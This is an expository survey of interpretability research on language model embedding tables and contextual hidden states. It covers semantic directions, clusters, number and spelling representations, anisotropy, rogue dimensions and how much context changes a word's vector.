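A tokenizer's vocabulary gives evidence about its training data, even without the model's weights. Byte pair encoding usually adds frequent sequences first, so a token's number roughly indicates how common it was in the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, used this to estimate how much spam that text contained. In the vocabulary of GPT-4o, they classed 773 of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly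 by gambling and pornography. This method measures the tokenizer's data, which may differ from the model's, but they also tested the model directly. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones. They suggest that the polluted phrases were common in the web text used for pretraining and absent from the curated data used afterwards. This could also explain why some of the longest rows in gpt-oss belong to phrases that the model can't translate.

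## What information the embedding table holds

Researchers can study a finished embedding table without running the model. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measures only input embeddings for this reason. To measure hidden states, researchers must choose sample texts to run through the model, and their choice can change the result.

The claim that an embedding table "contains" word meaning can mean several things. Some procedure may be able to recover the meaning from a row. Distances or directions in the table may reflect it. Or the model may use it, so that changing the part of a row that encodes it changes the output. A table can meet one of these conditions without meeting all of them.

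The claim that a row contains information about its token is weak by itself, because nearly every row is unique. A flexible enough program could memorize all the rows and return any fact about any token, such as the year a dictionary first listed it, but those facts would come from the program, not the table. Researchers guard against this by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a vector, on some rows and testing it on the others. If the probe succeeds on the others, rows with the same property must have something in common.

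### Directions that match human ratings

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. Three underlying scales, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive, account for much of the variation across dozens of such scales. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in embedding tables.

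Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept the 301 words that were single tokens in the models and 28 of the survey's 40 scales. For each scale $f$, they chose ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between the rows in each pair:

$$d_f = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^- \rVert}$$

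Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the rows for two opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel". A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its row and $d_f$. The procedure never uses the survey ratings, so fitting can't explain any agreement with them.

In three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlation between the scores and the human ratings was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the rating scale. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results. The scales were also related to each other much as they were in the survey. For example, when people tended to rate the same words as both soft and kind, the directions for soft and kind in the embedding table tended to point the same way.

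Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that vary the most. The first three components accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variance in the 28 scores, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first component was clearly good–bad in all three Gemma models, and the third was roughly active–passive. The second separated words like "plain" from words like "spicy" and "fiery", which differed from the survey's strong–weak scale. These percentages describe variance in the 28 scores, so they don't show how much of the information in the embedding table three dimensions hold.

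Earlier work had treated the overlap between directions as a nuisance and removed it with a transformation called whitening. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the tables, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. The overlap between "soft" and "kind" therefore seems to reflect how people use these words.

### Changing a row changes the answer

A table could have this arrangement even if the blocks did not use it. To test whether they use it, Kozlowski and colleagues asked each model whether it associated a word, such as "winter", more with one antonym or the other, and recorded the probability of each as the next token. They averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of presentation. Then they edited the row for "winter" by adding a vector that pointed along one scale and was 35% as long as the row, and rescaled the result to the row's original length. If the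 row initially had no component in that direction, this turns it by about 19 degrees and raises its cosine similarity with the direction from 0 to 0.33. In preliminary tests, edits of this size left the output coherent and did not change the word's meaning.

The edits also changed the models' answers on related scales. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a model more likely to call it "kind". The more closely two directions aligned, the larger this side effect was. It averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model. The relationship was the same in the two larger models, but the effects were smaller.

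This is the most direct evidence that the blocks use the semantic arrangement of the table, since only one row changed. The Gemma models use the same table for the unembedding, so the edit also changed the output score for "winter", but that change does not affect the relative probability of "kind" and "cruel".

In a tied model, the difference between the rows for "kind" and "cruel" is also the direction that favours "kind" over "cruel" in the output. An attention head could therefore shift the answer by copying part of the "winter" vector to the last position, even if no block processed winter as something kind. Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern and the larger ones are untied.

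### Clusters and stored word meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues chose their scales in advance, whereas Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used an algorithm to group the rows and then examined what the members of each group had in common. They divided the 50,265 rows of the embedding table in RoBERTa-base, a model of the same type as BERT, into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters that consisted of word fragments or a few specific words. Of the rest, they list 67 as clear cases of words grouped by meaning, including body parts, family relations, time zones and North American sports teams. Other clusters shared a part of speech, a capital letter or an ending such as "-ing".

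Labelling clusters by eye depends heavily on the researcher's judgement, so they added a statistical test. They took published ratings of words on five properties and compared the ratings in each cluster with those in 100,000 random sets of the same size. They counted a cluster as sensitive to a property if its ratings had less than a 1 in 20,000 probability of arising by chance.

| Property | Sensitive clusters (of 200) |
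|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Iconicity (whether the word sounds like what it means) | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

At this threshold, 1,000 comparisons should produce about 0.05 false positives, so chance can't explain the pattern. In the cluster that contains "horrible" and "terrible", 79% of the rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words. The two smallest counts are less reliable because two of the taboo clusters had only one rated word each, and the researchers suspect that the iconicity result reflects word length.

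Grindrod and Grindrod connect these results to meaning eliminativism, the view in the philosophy of language that speakers don't need a store of fixed word meanings because they can work out what a word means on each occasion from its context. The clusters show that RoBERTa doesn't work this way, since its rows hold semantic information before the blocks add any context. In a transformer that did, the rows would be only placeholders and the blocks would supply all the meaning.

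They also conclude that language models need such a store to process text, but a cluster analysis can't establish this because it shows how the rows are arranged, not what the blocks do with them. The editing experiment on Gemma provides some of the missing evidence. RoBERTa's input and output embeddings are also tied, so some clusters may reflect the table's use in prediction. But tying can't explain all such structure, because Papadimitriou and Prince found that the rows of untied input tables also matched human similarity ratings.

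### The nearest rows to "run"

A simpler way to examine a table is to pick a word and list the rows closest to its own. Two unrelated rows can have a high cosine similarity, so each similarity should be compared with the average for the table. This happens when the vectors in a table tend to point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Luisto computed the similarity of every pair of rows in 13 models and found averages from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in a small version of BERT. A similarity of 0.3 is slightly below average in RoBERTa-large but five standard deviations above average in RoBERTa-base.

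*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) corrected for this by subtracting the average row from every row before comparing them. The paper proposes replacing the learned table with vectors computed from each token's spelling, but first examines what learned tables contain. Shravan looked up the five nearest rows for each of 20 words in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest to "run" were all versions of "run" with a capital letter, a leading space or a leading full stop, and did not include "running", "runner" or "ran".

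On average, 46% of the nearest rows were such variants of the same word. The figure rises to 68% without two groups of words whose results are harder to interpret. Some words in those groups were not single tokens, so Shravan averaged the rows of their pieces, which makes words that share a piece look alike. The pattern does not depend on whether a model ties its input and output matrices. Shravan lists gpt-oss-120b as tied, although OpenAI counts two separate matrices. If it is counted as untied, variants made up 35% to 50% of the neighbours in the three untied models and 36% to 55% in the three tied ones.

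This result is consistent with the table holding meaning, because "Run" is closer in meaning to "run" than any other word is. The vocabulary gives the two tokens unrelated numbers, so the model had to learn from text that they are the same word. A list of only five neighbors can also leave out other related words, because a vocabulary may contain five or more forms of a common word. In a small model that Shravan trained, the ten nearest rows to "nation" began with two variants of the word, followed by "world" and "population", with "regime" a little further down.

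Directions in an embedding table can capture word properties well even when a word's nearest neighbours are mostly spelling variants, because cosine similarity compares whole rows, while a score on a scale uses only one direction. Suppose each word has its own direction, in which its row has a value of 3. All rows also share a "pleasantness" direction, with a value of 1 for pleasant words and −1 for unpleasant ones. Capitalized forms have the same values as the ordinary word, plus 1 in a "capital letter" direction. These invented numbers give the following results.

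| Row | Cosine similarity with "peace" | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.95 | 1 |
| joy | 0.10 | 1 |
| fraud | −0.10 | −1 |

The nearest row to "peace" is by far "Peace", and "joy" is barely closer to "peace" than "fraud" is. Even so, the pleasantness direction perfectly separates the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones.

The example also shows why averaging over ten antonym pairs helps. The difference between one pleasant word and one unpleasant word has length 2 in the pleasantness direction and about 4.2 in the two words' own directions. When the differences for ten pairs are averaged, the length in the pleasantness direction is still 2, but the combined length in the words' own directions shrinks to about 1.3.

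### Words with several senses

For static word vectors, there is a fairly precise account of how one vector combines the senses of a word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector for a word like "tie" is approximately a weighted sum

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{match}} + \dots$$

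The vectors on the right are the ones that training would have produced if each sense had been a separate word. For two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, the weights are

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}$$

The argument starts from a simplified model of text in which a topic drifts slowly and makes words with nearby vectors more likely. In this model, averaging the vectors of the words around every occurrence of a word, then applying a linear transformation shared by all words, gives that word's vector. The occurrences of "tie" divide into those about clothing and those about matches, so the overall average is a weighted average of the two groups' averages. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, which gives the formula.

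To test this, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new word throughout the text. They then trained vectors for the new words. With 1,000 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. The average was still 0.77 when the new words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

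For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1 to the closest combination of three sense vectors.

A word's senses can also be recovered from the vectors alone. Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector is close to a combination of at most five of them. The directions for "tie" included one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "scoreline" and "goalless", and one near "wires" and "cables". The fifth, near "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake, as the last direction often is. In a test of picking out a word's true senses from 20 candidates, a program based on these directions did about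 as well as non-native speakers of English.

They tested GloVe, word2vec and a related method but no transformer tables. Something similar would follow for a transformer under strong assumptions. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rows that would suit a token best if it had only one sense or only the other, and let $x$ be its actual row. Suppose that each sense produces an error signal proportional to the distance from its ideal row, with the same constant for both. The signals then cancel on average when

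$$f_1 (x - r_1) + f_2 (x - r_2) = 0$$

Solving for $x$ gives the same frequency-weighted average. In a real model, one sense may produce stronger error signals than another, and the signals may not be proportional to distance, so the weights could differ considerably from the frequencies.

If the formula holds even roughly, a rare sense will be hard to find with a neighbour list. If the river sense of "bank" had a weight of only 0.1, most of the word's neighbours would be financial words, even though the river component is still in the row.

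### Numbers

Numbers make a good test case because their exact values are known. Many current models have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so researchers can use a probe to try to decode the values from 1,000 rows of the embedding table.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that the embedding rows for numbers in GPT-2 XL contain strong waves, meaning that some combinations of coordinates rise and fall as the number increases, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 907, so it identifies the last digit, and waves with longer periods can separate 17 from 907. Early probes looked instead for a direction along which the rows increase with the number or its logarithm, and recovered the values only roughly.

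Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around such waves and tested it on numbers left out of its training. The probe decoded nearly all of them correctly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Accuracy dropped to zero when they shuffled the table's rows, so the probe had not just memorized them. The earlier probes therefore failed more because of their design than because the table lacked the information, and in general a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent.

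The waves are similar across models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input tables of eight models and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The similarities between number rows also matched across models much more closely than the similarities between rows for randomly chosen word pieces.

One experiment bears on whether models use this structure. In Llama 3 1B, the probe of Kadlčík and colleagues could not decode the embedding rows for 0, 4, 977 and 999, so they adjusted only these rows until it could. The error rate then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. They describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale.

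The other experiment, from *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested whether new blocks can use an existing table. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch on addition reached 54% accuracy. With a pretrained table held fixed and all other weights initialized randomly, it reached 100% in each of five runs.

Models can also add accurately with other arrangements. OLMo 2 32B gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, although its embedding table has hardly any trace of the waves and the wave-based probe does badly on it.

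Visible waves also don't guarantee that a number's last digit can be read from its row. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. Both models' embedding tables had waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the period-10 wave was stronger in the LSTM. They then trained linear probes to predict the last digit from the rows and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probes scored 85 on the transformer's rows but were at chance on the LSTM's.

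Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen. A wave with period 10 can appear just because the average row for numbers ending in 3 differs from the averages for other digits. Individual rows can be scattered so widely around these averages that the groups overlap completely. The frequencies of numbers in ordinary text show the same periods. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, the resulting table still had the waves, but the probe's score dropped to chance. A pattern in the averages therefore does not show that the individual rows contain the information. The comparison with human ratings avoids this problem because it scores each word separately.

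### Spelling

When "cats" is a single token, the model receives no direct information about its letters. Because a token's spelling is the same in every context, the token's row in the embedding table is a natural place to store that information.

The evidence on whether rows store a token's spelling is mixed. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) trained a small network to write out a token's letters from its row alone, tested it on tokens left out of training, and concluded that language models do learn which characters make up their tokens. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) set the simpler task of predicting whether a given letter occurs anywhere in a token. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used a probe to predict the letter at a given position. A linear probe could not extract this information, so the researchers used a nonlinear one, but they still concluded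 that the embeddings do not hold a token's characters.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a row can contain clues to a token's spelling without containing the spelling itself. RoBERTa's clusters include one for words ending in "-ing" and two for words ending in "-ly". If a row marks a token as an adverb, the token probably ends in "y". This helps a probe detect whether the token contains a "y" but gives little information about its third letter.

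*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes supplying the spelling directly, by making each input vector the average of an ordinary learned row and a second vector computed from the first 16 bytes of the token's text.

### When distances mislead

Neighbour lists and clusters depend on distances between rows. Many methods for analysing such data also assume that the points lie on or near a smooth surface (a manifold), which looks flat up close around any point and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the input tables of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

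Their test counts how many rows lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. If the points spread evenly over a surface with $k$ dimensions, the count $N(r)$ grows in proportion to $r^k$, and so

$$\log N(r) = k \log r + \text{constant}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $k$. If the slope changes significantly within a small enough distance, the surface either is not smooth there or bends very sharply. The test can't distinguish these two cases, because any finite set of points fits on some smooth surface if the surface is allowed to bend sharply enough.

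All four tables failed the test, but only at a little over 0.1% of the tokens in each: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia. One clear failure is enough to reject the assumption for a whole table, but the surface may not be smooth even around the tokens that passed.

The estimated number of dimensions also varied widely from token to token. At short distances in GPT-2, it was 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. These estimates are rough. In Llemma, the median and both quartiles equalled the model's full width of 4,096, which suggests that the method had reached its upper limit.

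Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause some of the irregularities. A few tokens that failed a stricter version of the test fit this idea, such as "monitor" and "affect", which can each be a noun or a verb. But they picked these examples after seeing the results, and most of the irregular tokens in Pythia were word fragments with little meaning of their own.

They also expect prompts containing irregular tokens to produce less stable output. In support, they prove that under certain conditions irregularities in the table carry through to the output of a typical transformer, but they did not measure the effect on actual prompts.

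The consequences for distance-based methods depend on what each method assumes. Distances measured along a supposed surface become unreliable, and so does any single estimate of the number of dimensions of the whole table. UMAP, a popular tool for mapping such data, fits a smooth surface whether or not the data has one, so neat shapes on the map may come from the tool.

Straight-line distance, cosine similarity and directions built from antonyms don't require the embeddings to lie on a surface. But where the number of dimensions varies, the same distance can include a handful of rows around one token and thousands around another. Ranking the neighbours of a single token is therefore safer than applying one cutoff for "close" across the whole vocabulary.

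## What a contextual hidden state represents

In "They walked along the river bank until dusk", the model uses the hidden state at "bank" to predict "until", and attention heads at later positions copy parts of it. It therefore helps if the state records both which word is at that position and what the earlier words add to it. All of this has to fit into one vector of the same length as the input embedding it started from.

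### Several uses for one vector

The token's own row remains part of the sum. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, wrote BERT's hidden state at position $t$ as

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t$$

where $i_t$ comes from the layer 0 vector, $h_t$ from all the attention parts, $f_t$ from all the feed-forward parts, and $c_t$ from constant terms. BERT normalizes the running sum after every addition, so $i_t$ is a rescaled version of the original vector. For a given layer 0 vector, the context can change the length of $i_t$ but not its direction. Mickus and colleagues caution that the terms are not independent, since the rescaling depends on the size of everything in the sum.

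The formula shows that the word's identity could survive, and there is evidence that it does. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared hidden states in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found that those of two occurrences of the same word are on average more similar than those of two different words.

A word's hidden state differs depending on how the word is used in context. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Everyone Was Right* with 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". For each word, they trained a linear classifier to tell noun uses from verb uses by their hidden states. They first removed the average difference between nouns and verbs across all the words, so the classifier could not rely on a general marker for verbs. In the last layer, it was right 94% of the time in Pythia-1.4B and 90% of the time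 in a model trained on about as much text as a child might encounter, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task was to tell whether a noun was used as a subject or an object, accuracy was 84% and 80% in the same two models.

A word's grammatical use only roughly indicates its sense. "Walk" means nearly the same thing as a noun and as a verb, while "bank" is a noun whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. The classifiers may also have detected traces of neighbouring words, such as "the" before a noun or "to" before a verb. Even so, vectors that started from the same row ended up in groups that a linear classifier can separate.

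The third use of a hidden state is to predict the next token. Houghton and colleagues measured how much of the difference in hidden states between words and between classes was a general difference between nouns and verbs. It was 5% to 10% before the unembedding and 12% to 15% after it. The unembedding therefore amplifies the noun–verb difference, as expected if different words tend to follow nouns and verbs. The difference between subjects and objects did not consistently increase.

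Attention also passes information from hidden states to later positions, and these hidden states already mix information from several tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly a small change to each input vector would change each hidden state in BERT. After the first layer, the token at the same position accounted for 30.6% of the total effect (the median over positions). This share fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the last layer. When a head in the seventh layer copies from the position of "bank", it therefore copies from a vector shaped mostly by other words.

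A hidden state from the middle of the network can contribute both to the prediction at its own position and to the computation at later positions. The last-layer state $x_i^L$ is used only for prediction, because the attention part of block $L$ reads the states that block $L-1$ produced, and no later position reads $x_i^L$.

These uses don't have to interfere with each other if they occupy different directions. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in the last layer of the six models they studied, and more than 99% of the differences between words remained.

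### Measuring how much context changes a word

Ethayarajh's measures of context dependence shaped much of the later discussion. The first, self-similarity, is the average cosine similarity between a word's hidden states in $n$ different contexts:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} \cos(x_j, x_k)$$

If context changes nothing, the value is 1. Lower values suggest that context matters more, but hidden states are often anisotropic, as are the rows of some embedding tables, so the value should be compared with a baseline.

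Four invented hidden states show the correction. Let "bank" be (3, 1, 0) after "river" and (3, 0, 1) after "savings", and let "the" be (3, −1, 0) and "run" (3, 0, −1). The two "bank" vectors have a cosine similarity of 9/10, which makes it look as if context hardly mattered. But the five pairs of different words have similarities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because every vector has the same large first coordinate. Their average, 0.86, is the baseline, and Ethayarajh subtracts it:

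$$\text{SelfSim}^*(\text{bank}) = 0.90 - 0.86 = 0.04$$

The two occurrences of "bank" are barely more alike than two unrelated words.

With this correction, self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models and was lowest in GPT-2. But the correction exaggerates this for GPT-2. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the corrected value cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. Ethayarajh found that any two words in GPT-2's last layer had a cosine similarity of almost 1, so the corrected value had to be close to zero regardless of context.

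Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they are not known for having many meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects how much its vectors vary more than its number of senses does. The models therefore don't simply assign each occurrence one of a few sense vectors. Occurrences of "bank" may form a river group and a money group, but the vectors within each group differ.

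A related measure compares the hidden states of words in the same sentence. In BERT, these states were more similar than those of random words, which would be expected if each held some information about the sentence's topic. In GPT-2, they were about as similar as those of random words.

Ethayarajh's best-known result uses a second measure, maximum explainable variance. It puts a word's $n$ hidden states into a matrix and computes

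$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, with the largest first. This is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the single direction that fits them best. A value of 1 would mean that one static vector, stretched or shrunk, could replace all of the word's hidden states. After subtracting the same measure for random words, Ethayarajh reported an average below 5% in every layer of all three models, and concluded that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

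The figure seems inconsistent with the formula. For vectors of equal length, the formula never gives less than the self-similarity, because the direction of the word's average vector already accounts for that much. Random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 had an average similarity of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more similar than that. The uncorrected measure should therefore be above 60% in those layers, but Ethayarajh reported about 30%. For BERT and ELMo, even the uncorrected averages were below 5%.

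The most likely explanation is that the calculation measured variance in the usual statistical sense, around the word's average vector, so the 5% would describe only how the occurrences differ, not what they share. Another of Ethayarajh's results supports this reading. Static vectors made from the best-fitting direction in BERT's first layer did better than GloVe vectors on most tests of word meaning, so that direction must contain a good deal of information about the word.

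### A few outsized dimensions

Cosine similarity has a weakness that affects all of these comparisons. It is a sum with one term for each dimension,

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

and a single very large term can dominate the rest. In the invented example, the first coordinate alone contributes 0.9 to the similarity of every pair.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same pattern in real models. They computed each dimension's average contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the three dimensions that contributed most and checked how well the recomputed similarities matched the original ones. The last column of the table shows this match on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

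| Vectors | Average similarity | Share from the top dimension | Match without the top three ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.95 |

Removing three of the transformers' 768 dimensions, less than half a percent, almost completely changed which pairs counted as similar in BERT's layer 11. At layer 0, the match between similarities before and after the removal was above 0.99 in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet and 0.77 in RoBERTa. Cosine similarity is therefore safer for comparing input embeddings than for comparing hidden states from the upper layers.

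Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions". In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. The outsized values often depend on whether the token is a full stop or the first token in the text, which has little to do with what most words mean. Setting one of these dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted next token. In BERT, the dimensions that dominate similarity had somewhat more influence on the predictions.

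A simple fix is to standardize the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by averaging each word's hidden states over several hundred sentences, then comparing the similarities between these averaged vectors with human ratings of word similarity. Standardizing improved the match in nearly every layer. The last layers had seemed to lose much of their information about word meaning, but once standardized they matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better.

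The two researchers also repeated Ethayarajh's analysis with and without the rogue dimensions, and found that the results depended heavily on those dimensions. The 2019 figures show what cosine similarity measures in those models, but they are weak evidence about how much context changes the vector's other dimensions.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

An early explanation for anisotropy was that word frequencies in training text are uneven, with a few words very common and most rare. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues against this explanation because transformers trained on images and audio are anisotropic too. It attributes anisotropy to attention itself, particularly to training that favours sharp attention patterns, in which a head puts most of its weight on a few positions.

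In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) identified counterexamples, including the large Pythia models, in which the vectors are spread fairly evenly over all directions. In these transformers, training adjusts the final normalization step in a way that evens out the directions.

The more recent *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) complicates this. It compared two transformers, one of them Pythia-1.4B, with Mamba models, which replace attention with a recurrent mechanism. One direction accounted for a much larger share of the variance in the transformers than in the Mamba models. In Jamba2, which combines both kinds of layer, the leading direction's share rose after each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed.

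The two findings about Pythia can both be true. Machina and Mercer's explanation concerns the normalization after the last block, while the comparison with Mamba covers the residual stream throughout the network. The measures also differ. Average cosine similarity can be high because all vectors share a large component, but variance along a direction is computed after subtracting the mean, which removes that component. The evidence suggests that attention tends to concentrate variance in a few directions, and that a trained model can still produce evenly spread vectors at its output.

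For interpretation, it matters more whether the leading direction holds something important. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, from the hidden states. Removing the leading directions reduced the probes' accuracy by similar amounts in transformers and Mamba models, although the leading direction is far larger in transformers. The nearest neighbours of a token's hidden state also overlapped strongly between Pythia and Mamba. Two models can therefore group tokens in much the same way even if the overall shapes of their hidden-state spaces differ a lot.

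### Dividing hidden states into word, class and context

Houghton and colleagues avoided average similarities and divided the hidden states into parts. They took the average state of each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$, and wrote it as

$$M[i, c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i, c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what the uses of "walk" have in common, $\beta(c)$ is what verbs have in common, and $\gamma(i, c)$ is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. An individual occurrence also differs from the average for its word and class in a way specific to its context.

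They applied this to three Pythia models and three OPT-BabyLM models, with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used 41,095 sentences labelled with their grammar, and each word had to occur at least ten times in each class. An average over as few as ten occurrences contains a good deal of chance variation, which could look like a word-by-class effect. They therefore split the occurrences in half, computed each part separately for each half, and counted only what was consistent across both. They also rescaled the dimensions as Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, but this had little effect on the size of the word-by-class part.

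In the last layer, the parts accounted for these shares of the variation between individual hidden states:

| Part | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% |
| Class | 1–3% |
| Word by class | 2–8% |
| Specific context | 56–72% |

Within each model family, the word's share was smaller in larger models. For noun and verb uses, it fell from 36% to 26% in OPT-BabyLM and from 22% to 19% in Pythia.

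Houghton and colleagues tracked the parts through the layers by leaving out the specific context and measuring each part's share of the remaining structure. The word-by-class part's share was less than 1% at layer 0 and between 5% and 24% in the last layer. It should be close to zero at layer 0, since "walk" has the same embedding row as a noun and as a verb. The small share at layer 0 may come from position vectors, or from capitalized forms, which the researchers grouped with the ordinary word.

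The word-by-class part might only reflect the preceding context, because nouns and verbs follow different words. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map on other words and used it to predict the word-by-class part from the hidden state at the previous position. In the last layer, the map explained 8% to 21% of that part. The rest depends on how the model combines the word with its context.

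In a separate experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had independent, additive effects. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed a small word-by-class part, detectable in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some word-by-class structure may therefore come from the network rather than the language, so finding it does not prove that each word behaves in its own way as a noun or a verb.

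The finding that a word explains 19% to 38% of the variation is compatible with Ethayarajh's figure of less than 5%, because the two figures measure different things. Four more invented vectors illustrate the difference. Suppose "bank" has the hidden states (4, 1) and (4, −1) in two contexts, and "walk" has (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The overall average is (0, 0), and the squared distances from it add up to 68. Predicting each vector by its word's average, (4, 0) or (−4, 0), reduces the total squared error to 4. The word therefore accounts for 64/68, or 94%, of the variation among all four vectors, but for none of the difference between the two "bank" vectors, since both belong to the same word.

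Houghton and colleagues compared occurrences of many different words, as in the first calculation. Ethayarajh measured, one word at a time, how much of the variation lies along a single direction. A word can have a stable average that distinguishes it from other words even if its occurrences scatter around that average in hundreds of directions.

### Recovering the tokens

Although most of the variation in a hidden state comes from context, the original token can usually be recovered from it in BERT. Brunner and colleagues tested this with 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the hidden states back to the layer 0 vectors, then found the layer 0 vector in the same text that was closest to each mapped state. For the last layer, the closest vector was the correct one for 93% of tokens.

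This task was easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary, since the texts had 58 tokens on average. BERT's layer 0 vectors also include position, so a trace of position could have helped. Still, without a fitted map, the nearest vector was usually correct only up to about layer 4, and accuracy then fell steadily. The information about the token stays in the vector, but its form changes. A map fitted on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens in the last two layers.

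Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a decoder-only transformer, two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last token, so that state almost always identifies the whole prompt. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output.

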